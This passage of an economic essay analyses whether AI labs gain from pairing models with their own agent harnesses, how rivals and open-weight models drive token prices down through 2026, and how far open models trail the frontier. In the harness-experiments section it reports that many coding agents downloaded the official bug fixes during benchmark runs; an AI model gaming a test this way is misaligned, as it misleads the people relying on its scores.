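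Thompson was answering the analyst Horace Dediu, who thought Apple had been wise to license Google's Gemini for about $1 billion a year instead of building a model. Thompson concedes that Dediu is mostly right about chatbots, where several models were already good enough, but thinks the argument fails for agents.

Thompson's reasoning resembles a theory that the Harvard business scholar Clayton Christensen set out with Michael Raynor in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), although Thompson doesn't name Christensen in the essay. While a product is not yet good enough for its customers, a firm that designs the interdependent parts together can get more performance from them than firms that connect standard parts. Once the product is good enough, customers stop paying for further improvement and begin to care about price, speed and choice. Standard connections then suffice, specialists replace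 the integrated firm, and profit moves to whichever part still limits performance. IBM designed its mainframes as a whole and earned most of the mainframe industry's profit. Many firms could assemble personal computers from standard parts, and much of the profit went to Intel for processors and Microsoft for the operating system.

Christensen's version adds a time limit to Thompson's, because integration earns a premium only as long as customers want more than separately made parts can deliver. The premium therefore depends on how far agents still fall short. They fall short very little on easier coding work, where Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than 90% of ordinary SWE-bench Verified bugs in every harness Liu and Han tried. On the harder FrontierCode tests, the best Claude model still fails about half the time, so customers there might pay for a better-matched model and harness.

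### Copilot Cowork

Thompson's main evidence from the market is Microsoft, which had planned to treat models as interchangeable. In March 2026 it announced Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step work across Outlook, Excel and other office programs. IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* reports that the product draws on the same harness as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, but runs in Microsoft's cloud. Thompson took this as an admission that, at least for now, a competitive agent needs a model and a harness from the same maker.

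Microsoft (2025) presented Anthropic's models as an addition to OpenAI's in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When it announced Copilot Cowork, Judson Althoff, who runs its commercial business, called Copilot "a system that makes every model useful at work", according to Technology Record's *Microsoft adds AI agents powered by Anthropic to Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Another executive, Charles Lamanna, says in TechFinitive's *Microsoft goes multi-model with Copilot Cowork* that Copilot picks the right model for a job regardless of who built it.

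Companies have reason to say such things while they depend on a supplier, so Microsoft's later actions are better evidence. When the product went on general release in June, customers in the test programme could already choose OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Microsoft planned to add a cheaper model of its own, Cowork 1 (Foley 2026, *Microsoft's Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*). So about three months after Thompson singled out the product as tied to one lab's model, it could run on a competitor's.

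This weakens his example but doesn't refute the argument, because the second model may not work as well, and GPT-5.5 was at first available only to testers. Still, it suggests that Microsoft relied on Anthropic's combination to get to market quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since urged companies to keep the software that directs their agents separate from any single model. MBI Deep Dives' *Defending the Enterprise Castle from the Model Layer* points out that he is not neutral, since Microsoft sells the infrastructure and security layers that would gain if models became swappable.

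### Experiments that change only the harness

Researchers can test how much a maker's own harness helps by running the same model in that harness and in another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does this by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5, the model Thompson had in mind, in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, no better than a coin toss. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's own Triframe harness in only 14.5% of resamplings.

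METR ran both agents without a human, whereas engineers usually check on Claude Code and correct it as it works. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. The harness could therefore still have helped in ways people noticed in daily use, but the result suggests that it didn't greatly improve what the model could do alone.

Another common problem is that models may have seen public benchmark tasks in training. To avoid it, *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 tasks from private company code and recent programming contests. It compared the labs' harnesses with deepagents, a neutral one. Liu and Han used public tasks but tested more models, and they cut the agents off from the internet after finding that many had downloaded the official fixes.

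| Model | Tasks | Maker's harness | Other harnesses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 private tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.5 | The same 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | Arjmandi |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified | 36, 37 and 36 solved in three runs | 37 and 38 solved | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 others in SWE-bench Verified | 95.1% | 93.1% and 93.4% | Liu and Han |
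| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45 hardest in SWE-bench Verified | 21 solved | 19 to 23 solved | Liu and Han |

Every gap in this table could be due to chance. Arjmandi's sample is so small that the true difference for Opus 4.8 could be anywhere from 10 points against Anthropic's harness to 7.5 points in its favour. Based on Liu and Han's larger set, Claude Code's lead with Opus 5.5 is between zero and four points.

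They reran the same model in the same harness to see how many results changed by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, 13% of outcomes typically flipped between identical runs, the same share as when they changed the harness. Changing the model flipped 26%. Many studies that report large harness effects ran each combination of model and harness only once. *Position* (2026), for example, cites reports that Opus 4.5's score changed by 4 to 10 points depending on its harness. In an experiment cited by Liu and Han, scores from ten identical runs differed by as much as 6 points, so chance may explain part of those changes.

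Some harness effects are real but don't favour the model's maker. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed both other harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it stopped when a long reply hit the length limit, whereas Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An average score can also hide effects in opposite directions. In Arjmandi's test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness trailed by 9 points on company code and led by 24 on contest problems. However, he chose that split after seeing the results, and the 24-point lead is based on only 19 problems.

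### Differences in cost

The evidence for the maker's harness is stronger on cost per task. Arjmandi estimates that each task GPT-5.5 solved cost $2.88 in OpenAI's harness and $3.39 in the neutral one. For Opus 4.8, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much, but token records are missing for 58 runs on the Anthropic account, and including them could change which harness was cheaper. The difference in speed was clearer. The median finished Opus run took 392 seconds in Anthropic's harness and 596 in the neutral one, and the neutral harness hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's.

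Better outside harnesses remove most of this advantage. Liu and Han found that Opus 5.5 cost an average of 42 cents a task in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the other harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that Claude Code's developers presumably didn't design for, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode and didn't solve a detectably larger share of tasks.

Independent harnesses also differ from one another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models in three open harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Some of that difference may come from how the harnesses count tokens. An inefficient outside harness shows only that its developers could improve it. The gap that matters for the labs'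 profit is between their own harnesses and the best outside one.

### When the fit matters a great deal

The largest measured effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The benchmark's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in that harness at its highest reasoning setting. In a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for handling long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same setting, and the run cost a third less.

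OpenAI had found the cause a few months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries. Turning on settings for both raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

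Thompson's argument predicts this effect, since the model performs far better under the conditions in which it trained. But outside developers can get the advantage too, because both settings are part of the service OpenAI sells them, and the company recommends using them. The lab keeps some control, because outside developers can store the private reasoning but can't read it. A harness that switched from one lab's model to another's halfway through a job would presumably lose that reasoning.

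Other gains from good memory management don't depend on a particular lab. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness to shorten old tool results and step in when work stalled. With a very small context window, the model then fixed 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43. The same changes also helped three other models without adjustment.

### How quickly outsiders catch up

OpenAI publishes the entire source code of its Codex harness. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* explains how other harness makers can match that harness, starting with its standard instructions and editing tool. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek publish their harnesses too, according to rickhigh. Connections to outside tools are also becoming standard. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking agents to databases and other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the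 following year.

Outsiders can also fit a harness to a model without retraining the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes an automatic method that needs only a few hundred practice attempts on software security tasks. A harness built for Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, raised its success rate by 32.2 points over a basic harness, while one built for another model raised it by 24.5 points. That second harness reduced the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. Matching a harness to a model therefore improves results, but a third company can do it. The lab has the benefit to itself only when it comes from training that nobody else can do.

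Labs don't seem to be pulling ahead through steady harness improvements. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and the number of tasks it solved among the 45 hardest was within one of its usual result. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found that token use nearly doubled with the model held fixed, while scores did not improve significantly.

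On coding jobs that take a few minutes to a few hours, the best models therefore solve between zero and about four percentage points more tasks in their lab's own harness, which also saves perhaps 15% of the cost per task compared with a mediocre competitor. An independent harness maker could offset the cost gap in Arjmandi's GPT-5.5 test with tokens that are 15% cheaper. Vaughan's editing tool and OpenAI's two settings suggest that outsiders can close larger gaps within weeks or months of finding the cause.

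The lead could be larger on jobs that last for days, because more of the work then depends on what the harness preserves, as it did in the ARC games. Labs are also still improving the model, the serving stack and the harness together. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* credits work on all three for GPT-5.6 beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an independent coding index at less than half the cost. The comparison is between complete packages, so the harness's share of the saving is unknown. Much of it could have come from a cheaper model, which OpenAI also sells to companies that build their own harnesses.

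## How rivals and open-weight models set the price of a token

Independent companies can nearly match the labs' serving costs and harnesses. How much a lab can charge therefore depends mostly on whether other sellers offer a model that does the job as well. Economic theory is clear about the extreme case, in which the sellers' products are identical.

### Identical products and spare capacity

Suppose two hosts sell tokens from the same open-weight model, and each spends 50 cents to produce a million. If one charges 80 cents, the other can win all the customers by charging 79. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 50 cents, because below that every sale loses money. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this competition in 1883. Economists call the result a paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit.

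If one host could produce a million tokens for 40 cents while its rivals' cost was 50, it would charge just under 50 cents, take the whole market and keep nearly 10 cents per million. A firm with a cost advantage therefore earns at most the difference between its own cost and its nearest rival's on each million tokens.

The result also requires each host to have enough machines to serve everyone. Suppose customers would buy 100 million tokens a day at 50 cents but only 80 million at 80 cents, and each of the two hosts can produce 40 million. At 80 cents, both sell everything they can make. Neither gains by cutting its price, because it couldn't serve the customers it attracted, so the price stays near 80 cents even though the cost is 50. The economist Francis Edgeworth raised this objection in the 1890s.

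### How well the theory fits tokens

Narayanan and Kapur argue that model inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually closely because models hardly differ, labs have similar costs, location doesn't matter, sellers can change prices freely and don't collude, and customers can switch easily.

The weakest claim is that models hardly differ. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from most labs. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, yet their share of tokens stayed below 30%. If buyers had seen no difference, closed models would have sold almost nothing. Caoui (2025) used randomised side-by-side comparisons of chatbot replies and found that consumers' tastes differ mainly over style, such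 as readability, length, tone and formatting.

These preferences don't protect a model for long. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and about four-fifths of the lost share went to newer models from rival developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue in early 2025. After Anthropic launched a replacement in late February, the older model's share fell by three-quarters in four weeks. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to be able to switch models, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably switch more slowly.

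Labs' costs are similar enough for the theory to apply roughly. Narayanan and Kapur point out that the labs adopt new training methods at almost the same time, so they spend similar amounts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) gives a counterexample, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 costing $340 million to train and DeepSeek-V3 costing $5.4 million. But training costs affect whether a lab can survive. Once they are paid, the cost of serving sets the lowest price at which the lab can sell another token. Google has the clearest advantage in serving costs, getting about 17% more tokens per dollar than its own TPU customers do.

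Location does little to protect a lab from rivals. Railways often had local monopolies, but a lab can serve most of the world from a few sites. Open-weight models make borders matter even less, because an American company that won't send its data to China can pay an American host to run DeepSeek's models.

Until mid-2026, sellers rarely changed their prices. Zhang and colleagues found that the list price of a closed model changed in only 4.8% of the months they observed. Labs competed by releasing better models instead, so an older model typically lost its customers without becoming cheaper. A buyer of plain tokens can change supplier by editing a line of code, but customers of the labs' applications can't switch as easily.

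Spare capacity is the condition most clearly missing in 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that chip rents at specialised cloud companies rose 48% in a year, and that one of them, CoreWeave, charged 30% to 50% more when leases came up for renewal. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass, but while it lasts, even tokens from interchangeable models can sell above marginal cost.

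### What a better model can charge

When models do differ, the buyer's alternative limits the price. Let V be the value of a completed task, q1 the better model's success rate and q2 the rival's, with prices per task p1 and p2. The buyer expects to gain V × q1 − p1 from the better model and V × q2 − p2 from the rival. The better model wins the sale only if its gain is at least as large, which means:

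p1 − p2 ≤ V × (q1 − q2)

If a task is worth $20 to a customer, a lab whose model succeeds 90% of the time can charge up to $2 more than a rival whose model succeeds 80% of the time. If the rival's model improves to 89%, that premium falls to at most $0.20. If each lab spends $0.50 to serve the task and the rival sells at cost, the rival's improvement cuts the leading lab's maximum price from $2.50 to $0.70 and its maximum gross margin from 80% to about 29%.

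| Rival's success rate | Largest premium | Leader's price | Leader's gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.00 | $2.50 | 80% |
| 89% | $0.20 | $0.70 | 29% |
| 90% | $0.00 | $0.50 | 0% |

The leading lab would need to be about two percentage points ahead to reach a 45% margin. A lab with a clear lead can therefore be very profitable, but it can lose most of its margin in the week a competitor catches up, even if its own model and costs stay the same.

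The premium also depends on how much a success is worth. In the earlier example a successful bug fix was worth $150, so one extra percentage point in the success rate justifies paying $1.50 more. On a customer-service reply worth $1, ten extra points justify only 10 cents. If a failure does damage, the buyer should add the cost of the damage to V. Demand on OpenRouter fits this pattern. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play rely on much weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers of programming tokens respond about six times as strongly to a model's capability as people asking trivia questions do.

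Buyers who can easily check results can avoid most of the premium by trying the cheaper model first. Suppose the leader's model solves everything the rival's 80% model solves, plus half of the rest. The buyer runs each task on the rival's model for $0.50 and sends only the failures to the leader for $2.50. The average bill falls from $2.50 to $1.00, the success rate stays at 90%, and the leader's revenue per task drops from $2.50 to $0.50. The leader could recover part of the loss by charging more for the hard tasks, since a half chance of a $20 success is worth up to $10, but it would need a way to identify those tasks or a separate model to sell for them.

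Automatic routers apply this idea across whole companies. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses an illustrative price list, based on market rates, in which the frontier model costs 25 times as much as the smallest. At those prices, a company that sent a fifth of its tokens to the frontier model and the rest to the smallest would pay 23% of the cost of using the frontier model alone. The saving depends on the router recognising which requests are hard.

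Businesses in 2026 pay a premium for the labs' top models, but only up to a point. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, reported in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that businesses took up Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 more slowly than expected. Some employers now set cheaper models as the default for their staff. Still, Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the labs' top models took 69.5% of businesses' spending in October, slightly more than the month before.

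Anthropic has kept some of its price premium. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in early September, Ramp's customers paid an average of 90 cents per million tokens to Anthropic and 48 cents to OpenAI. Kharazian, who runs Ramp's index, inferred that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking. The gap overstates any premium for quality if Anthropic's customers choose more expensive models or reuse less cached text.

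### Four prices that move differently

People often use "the price of a token" to mean different things. The list price is the rate a lab posts for one model. The effective price is total spending divided by total tokens, across all the models a group of customers uses. The price at fixed capability is what a buyer pays for a given level of ability, whichever model provides it. The cost per task also depends on how many tokens the model needs.

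The effective price per token and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions. In the earlier bug fix, the engineer used 2.12 million tokens for $2.40, an effective price of $1.13 per million. If the agent resent twice as much history at the same list price, the bill would rise by a third to $3.20, but the effective price would fall by 31% to $0.78, because the additional tokens would all come from the cheap cache.

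Agents have lowered the average price of a token across the market. Chris Clark of OpenRouter says in Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, that longer agent sessions lower the average because they reuse so much cached text. A falling average price therefore doesn't prove that a lab has cut its prices.

### The price cuts of 2026

However, the labs quickly cut their prices. Woolf lists the changes from June to September. The last column of the table shows what the tokens in the original bug fix would cost at each set of prices. The real bill could differ, because some models use more tokens than others.

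| Date in 2026 | Model | Input / output / cached, dollars per million | Bug fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | $2.10 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 / 6 / 0.10 | $0.42 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | $2.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | $0.08 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | $1.60 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 | $2.50 |
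| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 10 / 50 / 1.00 | $4.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | $0.80 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 | $1.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.10 | $0.60 |

OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price is the clearest case of an open-weight model setting the price. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with the cut, and Woolf notes that Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later pointed out that Luna was cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. The original DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April, would do the bug fix for less than 3 cents at DeepSeek's prices.

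OpenAI cut Luna's price five weeks after launch. Serving costs rarely fall that far so quickly, so either the launch price included a large margin or OpenAI accepted a much smaller one afterwards. PitchBook (2026) notes that it is impossible to tell from a price list whether a cut reflects better economics or a subsidy.

Anthropic responded in stages. In August it made Sonnet 5's temporary launch price of $2 for input and $10 for output permanent. In September Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's input and output prices but cut the cached rate by 75%, which lowers the cost of the bug fix from $4.00 to $2.50. On 22 September both companies released cheaper models. A week later OpenAI halved the cached rate on GPT-6.1 Sol. Cached text on that model, as on Anthropic's newest models, then cost 5% or less of the input price.

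Competition between the two labs can explain the price cuts on their stronger models, even without pressure from open-weight rivals. It also made each lab's top model harder to sell. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which at its launch price would have cost nearly seven times as much for the same bug fix. By December both labs had cut the prices of their top models too, and the bug fix costs $2.00 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $2.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

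### What businesses paid on average

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put the effective price at 68 cents per million tokens in early September, 41% below a March peak of $1.15. Ramp calculates this price by dividing what American businesses on its platform spend by the number of tokens they buy. Its figures leave out many of the largest contracts, which companies negotiate directly or through a cloud provider. A later version of the index put the peak at $1.22 in late February and showed a 48% fall by October. In November, Kharazian reported that the price had fallen another 21% in a month.

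The data company Silicon Data publishes an index of token prices that weights each model by its volume, so it also falls when buyers move to cheaper models. The index fell 54%, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to under $1 in October.

The two indices differ in level but move in the same direction. Both combine the effects of price cuts, a shift to cheaper models and more caching. Ramp's data suggest that the cheaper models were mostly the labs' own. The top models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in early September as businesses moved to mid-range models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Ramp estimates from payments to routing platforms that only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI used open-source models. Open-weight models can hold down the labs' prices even with few customers, as long as the labs believe that higher prices would make their own customers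 leave.

### The longer record

Over several years, the price of a given level of capability has fallen much faster than the average price people pay. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to compare models of equal capability, speed and context length, and found that prices fell 71% a year. The average price paid on OpenRouter fell only 17% a year, because buyers spent much of the saving on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price stayed roughly constant, even though models as capable as the best of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper.

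This explains how a lab can cut the price of intelligence every few months and still earn more per customer. Customers are paying for a newer model each time, so the lab must keep improving its models to keep that revenue. If models stopped improving, customers would have nothing better to upgrade to, and falling prices would directly reduce the labs' revenue.

Du's study estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-range ones, but finds no steady decline among flagships. The evidence is thin, because the price histories consist of 62 records that Du collected by hand, and the fitted curves explain only 19% of the variation for economy models, 31% for mid-range models and 3% for flagships. Du also defines a flagship as any model that charges more than $5 per million input tokens, so GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2, would count as mid-range. When a top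 model's price falls to $5 or less, the model leaves the flagship group and its price cut disappears from the trend.

The same paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly what five equal firms would produce. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but under the guidelines that US competition authorities adopted in 2023, anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The index is a poor guide to token prices, because two sellers can be enough to drive prices down, while prices can stay high with five sellers if all of them are short of chips.

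Du's most useful evidence is the price of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI launched it at $15 per million input tokens, and DeepSeek then released R1 at $0.55. Du infers that most of o1's price reflected market power rather than the cost of reasoning. By DeepSeek's own figures, its average serving cost was about 11 cents per million tokens, which supports this inference.

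### Whether volume makes up for lower prices

Lower prices can still bring in more money if customers buy enough extra tokens. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if the elasticity is below one. Some investors cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it.

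After a price cut, a lab needs more volume to keep its gross profit than to keep its revenue, unless its costs fall by the same percentage. Suppose a lab sells a million tokens for $1.00 and spends $0.55 to serve them. If it cuts the price by 41% and its costs don't change, its gross profit falls from 45 cents to 4, and it has to sell about eleven times as many tokens to make up the difference. If its costs also fall by 41%, it has to sell only 1.7 times as many.

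Published estimates of elasticity range from almost nothing to nearly seven:

| Source | What it compares | Extra tokens when the price is 1% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | The same model at different hosts, from day to day | Just over 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models in the same week | About 0.7% |
| *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens | Different models' prices and usage | 0.05% to 0.07% |
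| Tunguz | Ramp's customers, before and after prices fell | 4.3% |
| Tunguz | OpenRouter, before and after prices fell | 6.8% |

Tunguz's figures are the least reliable because he attributes all the growth in tokens to lower prices, although models also improved and many companies started using AI for the first time. The comparisons between different models understate customers' sensitivity to price, because expensive models are usually better in ways that benchmarks miss and sell well despite their price. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimated elasticity of 0.7 is inconsistent with sensible pricing, because a seller facing it would make more profit by charging more.

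Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same model. But some of the customers a host gains by cutting its price come from other hosts, so total demand must respond less to price than demand for a single host does. They therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run. Bertrand predicted that when products are identical, even a small price cut would win nearly every customer, but the economists find that a 1% cut brings a host only about 1% more tokens. Speed, reliability and habit seem to matter even when the model is the same.

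Recent spending fits a price elasticity near one, meaning that usage grows about enough to offset falling prices. Ramp's customers kept using more tokens in August and September, but their spending was flat, and in October it rose only 1.65%. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price fell 39% and spending rose 8%. It also put October's spending growth at 40%, far above Ramp's figure, so the result depends heavily on whose customers an index counts.

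Company budgets push the price elasticity of demand for tokens towards one. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months and then capped employees' use. According to SemiAnalysis, the cap is $1,500 a month per employee, with exceptions on request. If the price falls, an employee who has reached the cap will buy more tokens but spend the same amount.

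Anthropic's growth is the strongest evidence on the other side. Tunguz notes that its revenue rose 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 also made long-running coding agents useful, so customers were buying a new capability as well as a lower price. Repeating that growth would require another use as large as coding. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of spending in October. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% to 13.3% since June, but he expects that work to go to cheap, fast models.

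Narayanan and Kapur reject the idea that volume can rescue the labs. They calculate that if the industry had to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5%, it would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. This exaggerates the problem, because net margin is what remains after a company has subtracted depreciation on its buildings and machines. If half of revenue went towards paying for the investment, the industry would need $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, which is still a lot but not impossible.

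### Whether the shortage will last

Evans expects the scarcity that supports prices in 2026 to end. Companies have committed a trillion dollars or more to new data centres, and serving keeps getting more efficient. He attributes the shortage in the first half of the year to a surge in demand from one fairly small field, software development. When supply catches up, he expects the price to settle between the sellers' marginal cost and the value buyers get, and he sees more forces pushing it towards cost than towards value.

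Evans lists four things that could change this. Enough customers might need the very best model and be able to pay for it. The frontier might keep moving faster than efficiency lowers prices. The number of competing labs might shrink, or their models might come to excel at different things. Or the model might do the whole job, so customers don't need to buy other software around it. He points to mobile networks as a warning. Their traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude over 20 years and the industry takes in about $1 trillion a year, yet its share prices have stayed flat. Evans doesn't claim the comparison proves anything, and says nobody can know yet which outcome will happen.

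The counterargument is that shortages will return, because demand can grow much faster than supply. Xing notes in *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) that a popular new application can multiply token use tenfold within days, whereas a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and extra chip-making capacity takes about two years. Evans's own account partly supports this. He says the market has been short of capacity since 2022, and that a consumer product with hundreds of millions of daily users would overwhelm the data centres of 2026 at any price.

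A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of tokens, because software can raise a chip's output within weeks. Software improvements cut the cost of serving GLM 5.3 on the same Nvidia chip by more than half between early October and November. Xing expected supply to fall behind demand between 2025 and 2027, with occasional price rebounds. Chips did become scarcer in the second half of 2026, but tokens kept getting cheaper.

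If a chip's rent rises by 48% and its output doubles, the cost of a token falls by 26%, so a lab's profit margin shrinks only if its token price falls by more than that. Rising rents and falling token prices therefore don't by themselves support the conclusion in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge and that their position is getting worse. Silicon Data's token price index did fall by more than 26%, but partly because customers chose models that are also cheaper to serve.

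Renewed shortages would help the labs less than Xing's argument suggests, because the labs rent most of their chips. A lab that signed a long lease before rents rose can keep the benefit until the lease ends, but then the chips' owner can charge more. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects scarcity to support high margins at the labs. Narayanan and Kapur answer with the history of American railways, which earned an estimated 15% a year on their capital through 1860 while demand exceeded capacity. Many went bankrupt once enough track had been built.

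## Whether one lab or a few can stay ahead

A lab can charge more than its rivals only while its model succeeds at tasks on which theirs fail. The length of that lead also affects whether the model earns back its training cost. Tokens from even the best models may become a commodity if rivals catch up within weeks, but they could stay expensive for much longer if one lab can stay a year ahead or only two or three can keep up.

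### What creates a lead and what erodes it

Researchers at a lab propose changes to a model's design, training data or training method. They train small models with and without each change and keep the changes that help. These experiments need chips, so a lab with more computing power can try more ideas and test them on models closer to full size. The gains compound. If each of 20 changes lets a lab reach the same ability with 5% less computing, together they cut the computing needed to 36% of the original amount.

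Customers give a lab data it can train on where its contracts allow. A coding agent's records, for example, show which changes engineers kept and which they threw away. The kind of work customers do seems to matter more than the number of users. Google and Meta have far more users than Anthropic, but Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of both in coding agents.

Much of this knowledge spreads. Some researchers publish their methods, and others take theirs to a new employer, along with the knowledge of which experiments failed. An open-weight release lets anyone examine a model's design and train it further.

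A rival can also use distillation, which means sending the leading model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. At $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. thomaaaskirk argues in *Unit economics vs. the singularity* that a distilled model can reach similar performance for a fraction of the original's training cost, so the leading labs could be in trouble if progress slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to do this, and they hide most of their models' private reasoning, which would be especially useful to copy. A rival also can't distill a model until the leader releases it, so it can narrow the lead more easily than it can overtake the leader.

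### How far behind the open-weight models are

The best-documented measure of how quickly a lead disappears is how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and finds when a publicly sold closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

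The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, a study from the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

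Several other groups have measured the lag. Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the British government's AI Security Institute. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time-horizon measurements in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
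| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
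| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

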